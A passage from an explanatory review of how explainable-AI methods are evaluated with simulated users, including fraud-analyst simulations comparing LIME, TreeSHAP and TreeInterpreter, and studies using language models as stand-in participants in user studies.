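Martin and colleagues checked whether the simulated analyst made the same decisions as the real analysts on individual transactions. It predicted their decisions better than chance, but no better than the original fraud score did. The retailer therefore can't use the simulation to predict which frauds its analysts would miss.

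When the transaction was hidden, TreeInterpreter did about as well as before and TreeSHAP only slightly worse, but regret with LIME rose from 10.3% to 15.2%, a difference Martin and colleagues report as significant. LIME's explanations used only 31 of the 112 features across all the transactions, compared with 89 for TreeSHAP and 104 for TreeInterpreter. LIME's explanations worked poorly in place of the transaction, but they may still help when shown alongside it.

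The designer therefore has to decide what the simulated user sees before interpreting its ranking. Martin and colleagues suggest analysts might save time by working from only the score and a TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP explanation. They interviewed the analysts about which features mattered and got mixed support for the idea, but they didn't test it. Hiding the transaction would also remove the evidence an analyst needs to overrule the model.

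A poor simulated result is most informative when the explanation is supposed to supply the answer, as with the data errors. If a model trained on many examples can't extract the answer from the explanation, people probably can't either. When the user has other information, a poor result shows only that the explanation adds little for a model, which isn't limited by time or fatigue as people are.

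### Language models as participants

A large language model can read the same instructions as a person and needs no training on the task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven such models to repeat a user study comparing counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some matched people more closely than others.

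Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 newer models on adaptations of five earlier studies, including the 2023 study of human intuition and reliance. In that study's income-prediction task, people did best with examples, next best with no AI and worst with feature-based explanations. All 14 models produced rankings that correlated positively with this one, with an average correlation of 0.67.

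That is modest evidence because, with only three conditions, a random order has a one in two chance of reaching a correlation of 0.5 or more. Four models matched the human order exactly, and nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Six of the 14 models had intervals that included negative correlations.

The study's other task was to infer occupations from short biographies. The language models were so accurate without help that the explanations could improve little, and Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. This problem will probably grow as models improve, because a model that rarely needs advice can't show how people would use it.

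Kenny and colleagues also argue that a simulated ranking should hold if the language model's scores are off by a similar amount for each explanation, even if they are higher or lower than people's overall. Suppose loan officers are right on 72% of applications with similar cases and 70% with SHAP. If the model scores five points too high with similar cases and six points too high with SHAP, similar cases still rank first. If it scores five and eight points too high, SHAP ranks first.

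The bank can't know these errors without testing its officers. Kenny and colleagues find that rankings are most reliable when the types of explanation are clearly different and have large effects on people, and they recommend using simulation to supplement user tests. A language model might help the bank choose between showing similar cases and showing no explanation, but it is unlikely to settle a choice between SHAP and LIME.
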